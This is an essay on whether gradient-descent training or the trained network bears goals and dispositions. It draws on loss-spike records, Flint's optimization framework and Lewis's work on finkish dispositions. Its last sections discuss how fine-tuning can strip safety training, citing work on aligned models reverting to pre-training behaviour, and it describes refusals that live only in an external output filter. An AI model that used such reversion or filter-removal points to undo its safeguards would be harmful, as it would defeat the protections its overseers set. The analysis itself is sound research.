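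Damian and colleagues give the best reply. They argue that gradient descent at the edge of stability in effect minimizes the loss under the constraint that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. On this account, the target is still low loss, and 2/η is a ceiling. The sharpness stays close to that ceiling because a lower loss usually lies in a sharper region, much as a lorry with a speed limiter stays at its top speed because the driver wants to arrive.

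A thermostat connected only to a heater also corrects in one direction, and we still say that it has a target temperature. In winter the house cools by itself and the heater warms it, so the temperature stays near 20 degrees. But in a hot summer the house stays at 28, which shows that the thermostat was only keeping the temperature from falling below 20. To find out whether 2/η is a target or only an upper limit, we similarly need cases in which lowering the loss doesn't push the sharpness up.

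Several such cases support treating the limit as a ceiling. In the two-weight valley, nothing pushed s up, and it stayed at 18.9 instead of returning to 20. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that, with the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness typically drops near the end of training while the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. If the step size is small enough, the sharpness never reaches 2/η, though training is much slower. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) that gradient descent often ends well below the limit on some simpler problems.

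The value 2/η matters even less in ordinary training with random batches. In his talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) explained that batch noise makes the weights fluctuate before the sharpness reaches 2/η. These fluctuations lower the sharpness in the same way as the swings do, so it stops rising earlier, at a level that depends on the batch size as well as the step size. He regards self-stabilization as a very general property of gradient descent, and the steady rise in sharpness as the special feature of neural networks.

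The reply still leaves the sharpness limit as part of the target. When a run exceeds the limit, the loss can rise for a while before the sharpness falls, so during those steps training moves away from low loss and toward stability. The limit also slows the fall in loss along the central flow. The target set is therefore more accurately described as "low loss at weights where the optimizer is stable". Someone could cite the same feedback to call stability a goal in its own right, but they would have to describe that goal as staying below a limit.

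### Separating the targets further

With this qualification, low loss predicts what repeated runs have in common better than any particular behaviour researchers have tested on unfamiliar inputs does. The behaviours that do recur, such as continuing repeated patterns, mostly help to lower the loss. The misread passives are an exception. They deserve a better test, which would train BERT from scratch many times and fine-tune each resulting model.

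A more direct experiment would change a network's behaviour without changing its training loss. A researcher could take a copy of BERT that handles swapped subjects and objects fairly well and briefly train it to use the word-overlap shortcut, while keeping its loss on the original data the same. The researcher could then train another copy, which already used the shortcut, to handle the swaps, again without changing its loss. Both copies would then resume the original training. If they ended up with the same behaviour, training would be targeting that behaviour as well as low loss. If each kept its new behaviour, training would not favour either one.

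The result could still be ambiguous, because the two kinds of network may differ in sharpness, and both swings and batch noise push the weights toward flatter regions. The researcher should first measure the sharpness of both networks, then repeat the experiment with several step sizes. If a different behaviour survives when the step size changes, the limit on sharpness is probably the cause.

To test whether 2/η is only a ceiling on sharpness, a researcher could wait until the loss has stopped improving, move the network to a flatter point with the same loss, and continue training. If 2/η is only a ceiling, the sharpness should stay low. If the sharpness climbed back to 2/η with no gain in loss, the case for a second goal would be much stronger.

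## Where the boundary of the goal-directed system lies

The experiments so far have mostly tested whether the loss comes down again after the weights or the data are disturbed. Disturbing the other parts of a training run can show which of them the recovery depends on. We first need to define the system we are disturbing, because people use "gradient descent" to mean several different things.

### What "gradient descent" refers to

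"Gradient descent" can mean the update rule itself, which is to subtract the step size times the gradient. The rule describes how something else recovers from a perturbation, but it is a piece of mathematics, so nobody can perturb the rule itself. If we change its minus sign to a plus, we have written a different rule, and the original is unchanged.

It can also mean one training run, from the random starting weights until the engineers stop. It can be hard to tell which events belong to a run, because engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and sometimes go back to one after a problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of a family of language models, separates the path that led to each final network from the branches that the engineers abandoned. If "the run" means only the path to the final network, a disturbance on an abandoned branch does not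 count as a disturbance to the run.

Or it can mean the computer that executes the rule, which can recover or fail in ways the rule doesn't predict. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, when they trained small language models for a long time with unusually large step sizes. Some runs looked healthy for most of training and then got worse irreversibly. Before these failures, the scores that the last layer gives to possible next words had drifted far from zero. In exact arithmetic, the shared part of this drift is harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

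Computers round their numbers, though. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, values between 128 and 256 are spaced 1 apart, so scores of 200 and 200.3 both become 200. Two words then get the same probability when one should be 35% more likely than the other. In networks with 28 million weights, runs that stored and calculated the last layer in BF16 failed first. Runs that stored it in 32 bits but calculated it in BF16 failed later, and runs that used 32 bits for both stayed stable with all five seeds. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models at normal step sizes. Still, the experiment supports Flint's insistence on describing the physical machine, because every run used the same rule but stability depended on the number format.

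People may also use "the goal-directed system" to mean the weights as they change during training, or the whole training setup together with the engineers who maintain it. These two systems can recover from different disturbances.

### Disturbing one part at a time

For each part of a training system, we can ask whether the run still reaches a low loss after we change that part, and whether anything reverses the change. The table gives both answers for the one-weight network with the loss (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. We make each change while the weight is moving toward 3.

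| What we change | What the weight does | Whether the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, overwritten with 10 | Returns to 3 | No |
| Momentum total, overwritten with 20 | Swings away, then returns to 3 | No |
| Number stored in the data, from 3 to 5 | Goes to 5 | Yes |
| Step size, from 0.1 to 0.01 | Goes to 3 more slowly | Yes |
| Step size, from 0.1 to 1.1 | Diverges | Yes |
| Gradient code, which now adds 1 to every gradient | Goes to 2.5 | Yes |
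| Sign of the loss, from plus to minus | Diverges | Yes |

Only the weight and the momentum total recover. Suppose the weight has settled at 3 when we set the total to 20. The weight swings down to about −0.6, but the total loses a tenth of its value at every step while the slope pulls the weight back. After 100 steps, the weight is within 0.03 of 3. The program keeps replacing old gradients in the total with new ones, and never compares the total with a correct value.

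Adam's memory fades in the same way. With the K2-Horizon team's setting, the average of squared gradients keeps 95% of its old value at each step. If we made that average a million times too large, Adam's steps would at first be a thousandth of their normal size, and the error would take about 270 steps to fade. An average that is too small is more dangerous, because it makes the steps too large. *COPUS* (2026) describes this happening when batch size and step size increase together during a run. Adam's average still reflects the earlier gradients, so the loss spikes for a few steps until the average catches up.

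Training can continue even after the optimizer's memory is lost. After 210,000 steps, the K2-Horizon team discarded that memory for their largest model, which has 375 billion weights, but kept the weights. They also changed the mix of training text and raised the step size gradually from near zero. The loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps, then fell to 1.01 by 50,000 steps into the new phase and to 0.98 by its end. If they had discarded the weights instead, they would have lost everything the network had learned.

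Pausing part of the system also seems to do limited harm. Wang (2026, *Training, learning and inference*) paused the weights or the optimizer in three tests on small language models. The ability under study still appeared, but 1,800, 800 and 1,100 steps late.

A change to the data or the code can give the system a different target without making it less persistent. With the faulty gradient code, for example, the weight settles at 2.5 and returns there if we push it away.

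Reversing the sign of the loss can do this too, but only for some losses. The bowl (w − 3)² has no lowest point when turned upside down, so the weight moves away from 3 forever. The square-root program gets a new target at 0, because its original loss has a hump there. With the sign reversed and a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the estimate x by 0.6 + 0.2x². From 1.0 the estimate goes to 0.8, 0.58 and 0.39, and it converges to 0. The new target's basin is every starting point between −√2 and √2.

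### The same damage after training

Suppose we stop the one-weight run when the weight has settled at 3, save the weight to disk and overwrite the saved value with 10. It stays at 10 however long we leave it there. If we load it and resume training, it returns to 3.

This is the clearest evidence of where the boundary lies, because the two cases involve the same weight and the same damage, and differ only in whether the rest of the training system is running. The tendency toward low loss therefore doesn't belong to the trained network, even though that tendency produced the network's weights.

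We can't tell from the comparison whether the tendency belongs to the whole training system or only to the weights in training, because Flint's view and McShea's both imply that the damage will remain. The fact that a system needs a part also doesn't show that the goal belongs to that part. A car won't move without its fuel pump, but, as Flint pointed out, that doesn't make the pump the true source of the car's motion.

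The comparison is also about the values of the weights, not behaviour. A network with fixed weights can still bring a robot back to the door, and may do so even after some of its weights are damaged. When Wang switched off components of trained networks, others sometimes took over. This is tolerance of damage rather than repair. If we later switch off the backup as well, nothing in the network will rebuild either component, whereas further training might.

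### Telling the engine from the object

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint uses "duality" to mean how far we can separate the part of a system that optimizes (the engine) from the part it changes (the object). A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, but a tree isn't, because it has no separate part that grows the rest.

Training is closer to the robot. The weights look like the object, and the optimizer, loss and data look like the engine. The disturbance test divides the system in nearly the same way, since the weights recover from disturbances and most of the other parts don't. A reader of Flint's essay considered a definition based on this pattern, in which a system contains an optimizer if it is robust to changes in the object but brittle to changes in the engine.

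The same reader then gave a counterexample. An AI system could reliably pursue a goal and keep working when a server fails or a hard drive corrupts some of its data. Its engine would also be robust, but we would hardly conclude that it contained no optimizer. The reader kept the pattern as a rule of thumb but no longer as a definition.

Large training runs already have some of this robustness. The K2-Horizon team's software saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps and restarts a run from the latest valid one after a hardware fault. The optimizer's memory, which is also part of the engine, recovers by itself. The object does some of the engine's work too, because the program uses the current weights to calculate the gradient. A part's brittleness is therefore better evidence of where engineers have built in protection than of where the goal is.

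Flint's other idea, retargetability, is more helpful. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target while leaving it equally robust. We can send a robot to a different place by changing a few values in its memory, but no tiny change will make a ball settle in a different part of a valley. The tree is in between, since to retarget it we would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

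Training is easy to retarget, though not always by changing a single example. If the data contained a hundred copies of the number 3 and we changed one of them to 5, the weight would settle at 3.02. But changing the one line of code that selects the dataset could make it settle at a very different value. This ease of retargeting distinguishes training from the marble in a bowl, which Nagel's condition couldn't do. It may only be a difference between computers and bowls, though, because a single edit would also retarget a simulated marble.

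Retargeting also shows where a system stores its target. To retarget a training run, we edit the loss or the data, and we can leave the weights alone. To retarget the trained controller that drives a robot to the 3-metre mark, we have to edit the weights, because they store that target. If a language-model agent takes its goal from a prompt, we can retarget it by editing the prompt. If the goal belonged to the same system during and after training, we would have to explain why the place where we change it moves when training ends.

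### Loss spikes in large runs

Large runs sometimes go off course without anyone deliberately disturbing them. In a loss spike, the loss jumps far above its recent level. *COPUS* explains that recent work distinguishes narrow spikes, which disappear by themselves within a few steps, from wide ones, which need intervention. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the makers of K2-Horizon, reports going back to a checkpoint only for wide spikes.

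The best-known early case is PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google described in 2022. Its loss spiked roughly 20 times. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had come just before the spike.

The spikes must have come from the combination of particular batches with the state of the weights and optimizer at the time. When the PaLM team fed the same batches to the network from different checkpoints, the spikes did not recur. Chen and colleagues found something similar in small networks, where skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier memory only postponed the next one. One plausible explanation is that the run was already near the edge of its basin, where an ordinary batch could push it out.

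Some teams have since built the response into the training program. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the program detects a spike, skips the update and puts the data in a later batch. If the spike continues, it also lowers the step size. The engineers chose these responses in advance, so they don't have to be present when a spike occurs.

The Kimi Team went further in *Kimi K2* (2025) and changed the optimizer to keep one common cause of spikes from building up. Attention layers weigh pieces of text by scores, and very large scores can make training unstable. After each update, the modified optimizer checks the largest score in each part of an attention layer. If that score is 200 and the limit is 100, the optimizer multiplies each of the two sets of weights that produce it by about 0.71, which halves the score.

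Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, using a correction that limits attention scores to 100. Its largest scores reached that limit early and came down after about 30% of training, without anyone adjusting the limit. In a smaller run without the correction, the scores had passed 1,000. Because the runs differed in size, we can't say how many spikes the correction prevented. Another team later adopted it for *Motif 3* (2026).

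### Whether the engineers are part of the system

A training run can still depend on people, as it did for K2-Horizon's largest model. A monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and rose above 1.2 during them, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike.

Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there. The run got past this point only after restarting from step 196,000. It failed again near step 200,520 and restarted more than forty times from the same checkpoint, until going back to step 200,000 solved the problem. The team had set no limit on such repeats, because engineers can see from repeated failures at the same step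 that they need to choose an earlier checkpoint.

We can draw the boundary in at least three places, and each gives a system with a different basin. The training system by itself survived many spikes, including 83 in the first phase of the run that lie on the path to the final network. Another 184 spikes in that phase lie on abandoned branches, though this figure counts a spike again each time a restart reproduced it. Adding the monitor and the saved checkpoints gives a system that can also survive some spikes that would otherwise have ruined the run. Adding the engineers gives one that can escape when the monitor is stuck.

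Restoring a checkpoint is a different kind of recovery from following the gradient. Gradient descent adjusts the damaged weights back toward low loss, whereas restoring a checkpoint replaces them with an older copy. The persistence in this case belongs to a system that includes the stored copies and the person or program that restores them.

A reasonable rule is to include anything whose response to the disturbance helps bring about the recovery. Under this rule, the engineer who chose step 196,000 is part of the system that recovered from that spike. The power supply isn't, because it does the same thing whether the loss is rising or falling. Flint similarly suggested that we could take an external power source for granted when we analyse a system.

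This rule creates a problem for the whole-system view. The training data don't respond to disturbances either, so the rule puts them outside the system, as a field theorist would. Flint could reply that the data help determine where the weights go, so a system without them has no particular target. We can therefore use the rule to decide when to count the engineers as part of the system, but not to choose between Flint's view and McShea's.

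The system that includes the engineers has a different goal from the training system, not just a wider basin. When the K2-Horizon team changed the mix of text, the average loss went from 0.88 to 1.10. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they measure performance on different data. The engineers were willing to change what the loss measured because their goal was a better model, which a low loss usually helps them reach.

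### Whether extra dimensions can make any basin look wide

Another reader of Flint's essay objected that the width of a basin depends on how we describe the system. Suppose we add 20 unused variables to the one-weight program, each with ten possible values, and reset them all to zero at every step. The basin now contains 10^20 times as many states, but the target set is no larger. If we measured optimizing power by comparing the two sizes, we could make any program look like an extremely powerful optimizer by adding unused variables.

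A reader suggested choosing the simplest description of the system but accepted that the answer might still depend on the observer's assumptions. Flint's insistence on physical descriptions helps only a little, because unused variables could physically exist in the computer's memory.

Tugby's definition of a disturbance gives a better answer because it counts only changes that would prevent the outcome if the system didn't compensate. Overwriting an unused variable wouldn't keep the loss high even if the variable were never reset, so resetting it doesn't count as a recovery with respect to low loss. We should therefore measure the basin only along dimensions that affect the outcome. A review published with *The ground of optimization* notes that attractors covering only some of a system's dimensions are standard in the mathematics of dynamical systems, so we can leave the others out.

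Real networks still have something like unused variables. Many training programs, including K2-Horizon's, shrink every weight slightly at each step. A weight that has no effect on the output drifts toward zero, just as the extra variables do. So a network with a billion weights may have far fewer than a billion dimensions along which it can truly recover.

An experimenter who adds noise to the weights of a partly trained network should report how much the noise raised the loss, as well as how far it moved the weights. If two disturbances raise the loss equally, one may still be harder to recover from, because it may leave some units inactive, with no gradient to reactivate them.

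## What the answer implies about the bearer of dispositions

A weight saved on a disk does not change, but it would move toward low loss if somebody resumed training. It therefore seems to have what philosophers call a disposition, which is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition, because a fragile glass would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

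A trained network involves at least two dispositions. One is trainability, the disposition to reach low loss when trained. Another is the disposition to respond to inputs in certain ways, such as labeling pictures of cats "cat". These may have different bearers, so deciding which system has the goal of low loss may not tell us which system is disposed to give those responses.

### Finks and Lewis's repair

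The simplest analysis defines a disposition by what would happen. For example, a wire is live if and only if it would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample that the philosopher C. B. Martin published in 1994. A device called an electro-fink detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple analysis counts it as live even while it is dead. A reversed version of the device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor approaches, so the simple analysis wrongly counts that wire as dead.

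A disposition is finkish if the condition that should trigger it would remove it instead. David Lewis pointed out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit breaker can work the same way as Martin's device. Suppose the response in question is a current that is strong enough and lasts long enough to electrocute somebody. The breaker lets the current start but cuts it off before that happens.

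Lewis repaired the analysis by looking at what the thing is like before the test. On his account, a glass is fragile if it has an intrinsic property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break, provided the glass kept the property long enough. An intrinsic property is one that an exact duplicate of the glass would share, whatever its surroundings. The property must also be everything that the glass contributes to the breaking. If the glass has only part of what it must contribute, and the blow would supply the rest, the glass isn't fragile yet.

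Lewis insisted on intrinsic properties because of cases like Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt, but Lewis thought the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother rather than to Willie, because the property that causes the harm is the brother's.

Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis by saying that the wire attached to the electro-fink really is live. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, agrees that finks do not refute the simple analysis but offers other counterexamples. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, thinks that Lewis dealt with finks but not with masks, which block a response while leaving the disposition in place. For example, packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile.

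### Causal bases

The property that, together with the blow, causes the glass to break is the causal basis of its fragility. Many writers call it the categorical basis, but Lewis avoided that term because he did not want to decide which properties are dispositions. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that every disposition must have a causal basis. They defined it as the property or group of properties that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the response. If the response is a matter of chance, the basis and the stimulus need only be sufficient for the response to have that chance of occurring.

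That last clause is useful for chatbots, which usually pick each word at random according to the probabilities the network calculates. If a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the basis has to explain that probability, but not why the network said "yes" on this occasion.

Prior and her colleagues also argued that a disposition is distinct from its basis, because objects can be fragile for different reasons, such as an irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules. Neural networks are an even clearer example, since swapping two units in a layer changes the list of weights but none of the network's answers. David Armstrong disagreed and identified each disposition with its basis. We don't need to settle this to find the bearer, because on both views whatever has the basis has the disposition.

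### Who is disposed to reach low loss

The same weight can reach 3 in a program with one step size and diverge in a program with a different step size. Lewis held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, so the difference must lie in the programs. The weight is then like Willie, and the optimizer is like his brother. This favours Flint's view.

Someone who thinks the weights bear the disposition could reply by describing the stimulus in more detail. The weight would reach 3 if trained with the loss (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, so it has that disposition whichever program it is in. Philosophers have replied in the same way to Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key that can no longer open his front door because somebody has changed the lock. Perhaps the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and it still is.

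If this reply is right, the weight has the disposition. But it is equally disposed to reach any other number a programmer puts in the loss, so such dispositions are too common to support a claim about goals.

Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that the reply about the key fails and that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them without changing internally. Her examples include weight and vulnerability. On the moon, a suitcase presses less hard on a scale, and a house becomes more vulnerable to burglars if the police stop patrolling its street. If she is right, the weight can have a disposition to reach 3 in one program and lack it in the other.

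Field theory needs extrinsic dispositions, because McShea's entities lose their direction when they leave the field. But philosophers disagree about whether any exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia article accepts McKitrick's conclusion that they do, while Seungbae Park argues that neither her definition nor her six examples establish it. Contessa's draft (2010) also distinguishes the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic from the claim that all their causal bases are intrinsic. So even if the weight's disposition is extrinsic, that doesn't settle whether the optimizer is part of its causal basis.

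Lewis thought the choice of bearer often doesn't matter. If he and a certain disc came together, he would see yellow. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair is disposed to produce the sensation. The choice matters if bringing them together would change the dispositions of only one of them.

Loss of trainability is one such case. Training can leave a rectified unit stuck at a weight from which it never recovers, while a fresh weight in the same program would reach the target. Trainability therefore depends partly on the weights, and training can destroy their contribution to it. The training system has also become less trainable, but that description doesn't identify which part changed.

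It is also unclear what counts as reaching low loss when engineers intervene. Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish that he hears somebody strike. When he is nearby, a struck dish ends up broken, but calling it fragile would be misleading at best, because fragile things break by a more direct process. However, a virus can be lethal even if it kills only by letting in other infections. The K2-Horizon run got past one of its loss spikes only because engineers chose an earlier checkpoint. If trainability is like fragility, the training system was not disposed to survive that spike by itself, but if it is like lethality, the system was perhaps disposed to survive the spike as long as the engineers were nearby.

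### Who is disposed to give the answers

After training, we can delete the optimizer, the loss and the data, and the network will still give the same answers. By Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition, these three are therefore not part of the basis of those answers.

The bearer of the dispositions is the trained network, understood as the weights in their architecture on a working machine. The weights alone are not enough, because their effect depends on the architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them. Suppose a file contains the weights 2 and 3. Given an input of 4, a network that multiplies it by both weights outputs 24, while a network that multiplies it by the first and adds the second outputs 11. The machine is also needed, because neither network produces an output until a computer runs it.

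Some of a chatbot's apparent dispositions don't belong to the network even in this sense. Suppose a company runs a separate program that reads each answer and replaces dangerous ones with a refusal. The chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a poison, but a copy of the network without the filter will explain it. The disposition to refuse belongs to the larger system, in which the filter produces the refusals much as Willie's brother protected Willie. If training had instead changed the weights so that the network refused, the copy would refuse too.

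The same test applies to instructions. A network that pursues low emissions only when its system prompt assigns that goal is disposed to pursue them when told to, not regardless of the prompt. A copy of the network will keep this conditional disposition.

### From the goal to the dispositions, and back

The trained network can have dispositions of its own even if the goal belongs to training, because a thing can have a disposition without persistence or plasticity. A glass is fragile, for example, although it doesn't repair itself once broken and has no tendency to reach the broken state from many different starting points.

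The glass example also shows that a thing can have a disposition even if another system produced it in pursuit of a goal. A glassblower may heat and slowly cool a joint to make it less fragile, and the glass is then tougher, though the goal was the glassblower's. Similarly, training could have low loss as its goal and produce a network that has no goal but has thousands of dispositions to answer questions in particular ways.

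If a thing's dispositions were its own only when nothing else gave them to it, the glass would have none of its own, and neither would a person whose habits come from genes and upbringing. We also can't infer the network's dispositions from the goal of training, because McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT had different dispositions after the same fine-tuning.

It also doesn't follow that something with a disposition has a goal. A network that labels pictures is disposed to output "cat", and a glass is disposed to break, but neither disposition shows that there is a goal. A goal would require a pattern among many dispositions. The controller on the straight track is disposed to output +0.6 when the robot is at 0 and −1.4 when it is at 10. It has a similar disposition for every other position, and together these dispositions bring the robot to the 3-metre mark from anywhere on the track.

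Even this pattern doesn't guarantee persistence. Reversing the motor makes the robot move away from the mark, although the controller's dispositions to output numbers stay the same. The tendency to return to 3 metres therefore belongs to the robot with its motor connected properly, and the network is only part of the basis for that tendency.

A goal in Nagel's sense requires dispositions, because persistence and plasticity are themselves tendencies to behave in certain ways. But a system can have dispositions without having a goal, so if we found that a network had no goal, we would still have good reason to study what it is disposed to do.

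### How training explains what the network does

Training explains the network's dispositions without having them. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps show how. A triggering cause sets off a process, while a structuring cause explains why the system was arranged so that this trigger would have this effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring, but it rings a bell instead of turning on a light because an electrician connected the button to the bell.

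When the CoinRun network runs past a coin, the picture on the screen triggers its next move. Training may have ended years earlier, but it is a structuring cause of that move, because the network would not respond to the picture by moving right if the coins in its training levels had been somewhere else.

This lets us accept "the network does this because it lowered the loss" without concluding that the network is trying to lower the loss. The sentence describes how the network came to have its weights. In the same way, the electrician may have connected the button because the owner wanted to know when visitors arrived, which explains the wiring without implying that the button has a goal.

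The distinction is less clear while the weights are still changing. A training example triggers an answer from the network, and the resulting update changes how the network will answer later examples, so the example is a triggering cause of one answer and a structuring cause of others. With fixed weights, a new input can only trigger an answer. People may move so easily from claims about what training tends toward to claims about what the network tends toward because the same events are involved in both during training.

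### Further training as a fink

Further training can also change a disposition just when we try to observe it. Suppose we want to know how a network would answer a question, but an optimizer updates the weights every time the network answers. The optimizer seems to be a fink, since asking the question changes the basis of the answer.

A network's disposition to give a single answer usually isn't finkish during training, because the network finishes calculating its answer before the gradient is calculated and the weights change. The disposition may disappear afterwards, but a glass also stops being fragile when it breaks, and that doesn't make its fragility finkish.

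By contrast, training can interrupt a disposition that takes many steps to show itself. For example, the robot on the track might start at 0 with a stored target of 3 while its developers, who now want it to stop at 5, are still training it. After every move, an update closes half the remaining gap between the stored target and 5. The robot is disposed to stop at 3 when it sets off, and it would do so if its weights were fixed. But the updates raise the target as the robot moves, so it goes past 3 and stops at 5. As with Lewis's circuit breaker, the process begins and the change interrupts it partway.

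Toby Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* suggests how to test for a disposition in such cases. It defines ideal conditions as those in which the actual laws of nature hold and no outside fink or antidote is present. Handfield accepts that this isn't a satisfying analysis, but it sensibly implies that an experimenter should switch off the updates before testing the robot.

The advice assumes that the optimizer is outside the thing we are testing. If we test the robot, its network and the optimizer together, the fink is part of what we are testing. Sungho Choi argues that an object can't have a disposition if it also has an internal property that would remove that disposition whenever the stimulus came. On his view, this larger system was never disposed to stop at 3. Lewis allowed that one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once, so he could say that the system was disposed both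 to stop at 3 and not to. Other philosophers have criticized Choi's view, and the disagreement means that where we draw the boundary can affect which dispositions we find, as well as what has them.

Training can also supply a disposition that was missing. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a computer virus but would write one after an hour of fine-tuning. It is not yet disposed to write one when asked, for the same reason that a dead wire attached to an electro-fink is not live. It does have a disposition to acquire that disposition. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights should care about both dispositions.

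### When fine-tuned models revert

Some experiments suggest that language models are especially ready to regain old dispositions. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it on far less data to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, among other things. This second stage is called alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues argue that models resist alignment and tend to return to what they learned in pre-training, a property they call elasticity.

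Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next word fragment a probability of one half, a computer can store that fragment in one bit. If the probability is one in a hundred, it needs about 6.6 bits, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better. They argue that when further training disturbs a model, the larger an earlier dataset is, the less the model's compression of it changes. Pre-training uses far more data than alignment, so the model should lose its alignment first.

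*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Ji and colleagues. In the first, training an aligned model to behave as it did before alignment consistently gave a lower training loss than training an unaligned model to behave well. In the second, models trained on more examples of good behaviour did better at first but got worse faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. Ji and colleagues also found that elasticity increased with model size and the amount of pre-training data.

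They acknowledge that their theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and that cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pre-training and alignment. They also acknowledge that they have not worked out how much data a model needs before elasticity appears. The 2026 work adds that some training examples cause much more reversion than others, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

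That work describes the pre-training data as exerting a stronger "pull" on the model. Taken literally, this would put the tendency in the data, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use the pre-training text, so the text can affect the result only through the weights it helped to produce. In Dretske's terms, pre-training is a structuring cause of how the weights respond to new examples, and the new examples trigger the response.

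A network with two weights shows how this can work. It multiplies an input of 1 by both weights, its loss is the squared error, and the step size is 0.01. Suppose pre-training leaves the weights at 3 and 1, so the output is 3. Fine-tuning the network to output 0 then moves the weights to about 2.8 and 0. If we train it to output 3 again, its output reaches about 2.5 in ten steps. A new network with both weights at 0.1 also starts with an output close to 0, but after ten steps of the same training its output is only 0.03.

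The two networks gave nearly the same answer and received the same training, so the difference in how quickly they learned must come from their weights. The fine-tuned network isn't disposed to output 3, because its second weight is 0. But it still has the large weight from pre-training, which is half of the basis for that disposition, and further training soon restores the other half. It is like Lewis's glass that has part of what fragility requires and would gain the rest when struck.

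The network's quick return to its old output doesn't show that it tends to revert, because it also changes quickly in the opposite direction. When trained to output −3, which it has never done, it reaches about −2.5 in ten steps. An experiment on a language model should therefore include a similar comparison, by fine-tuning the aligned model toward a third behaviour that is as hard to learn as the old one. If the model learned both equally fast, it would be easy to change but would have no particular tendency to revert. The two-weight network also doesn't reproduce the asymmetry that Ji and colleagues found, since fine-tuning its output from 3 to 0 took about as long as training it back to 3.

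More heavily aligned models may decline faster simply because they start further from the behavior that harmful fine-tuning trains. In the network with one weight and the loss (w − 3)², a weight of 10 moves 1.4 toward 3 in its first step, while a weight of 5 moves only 0.4. The weight that starts further away moves faster, but it doesn't overtake the other. It would be more surprising if a heavily aligned model ended up behaving worse than a lightly aligned one after the same harmful fine-tuning, because distance alone would not explain that.

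Reversion also differs from persistence because an aligned model stays aligned if nobody trains it again. In the experiment with bad examples, the training system was moving toward low loss on new data that rewarded the bad behaviour. A better test of persistence would be to fine-tune the model on unrelated text, such as recipes, and see whether the old behaviour came back.

If the behaviour did come back, the weights would be the best candidate for the bearer of the disposition, since the same recipes and optimizer would not produce that behaviour in a network with a different history. A stretched rubber band in a freezer is similarly disposed to shrink when it thaws. The tendency would be real and based in the weights, but it would appear only while they were being trained.
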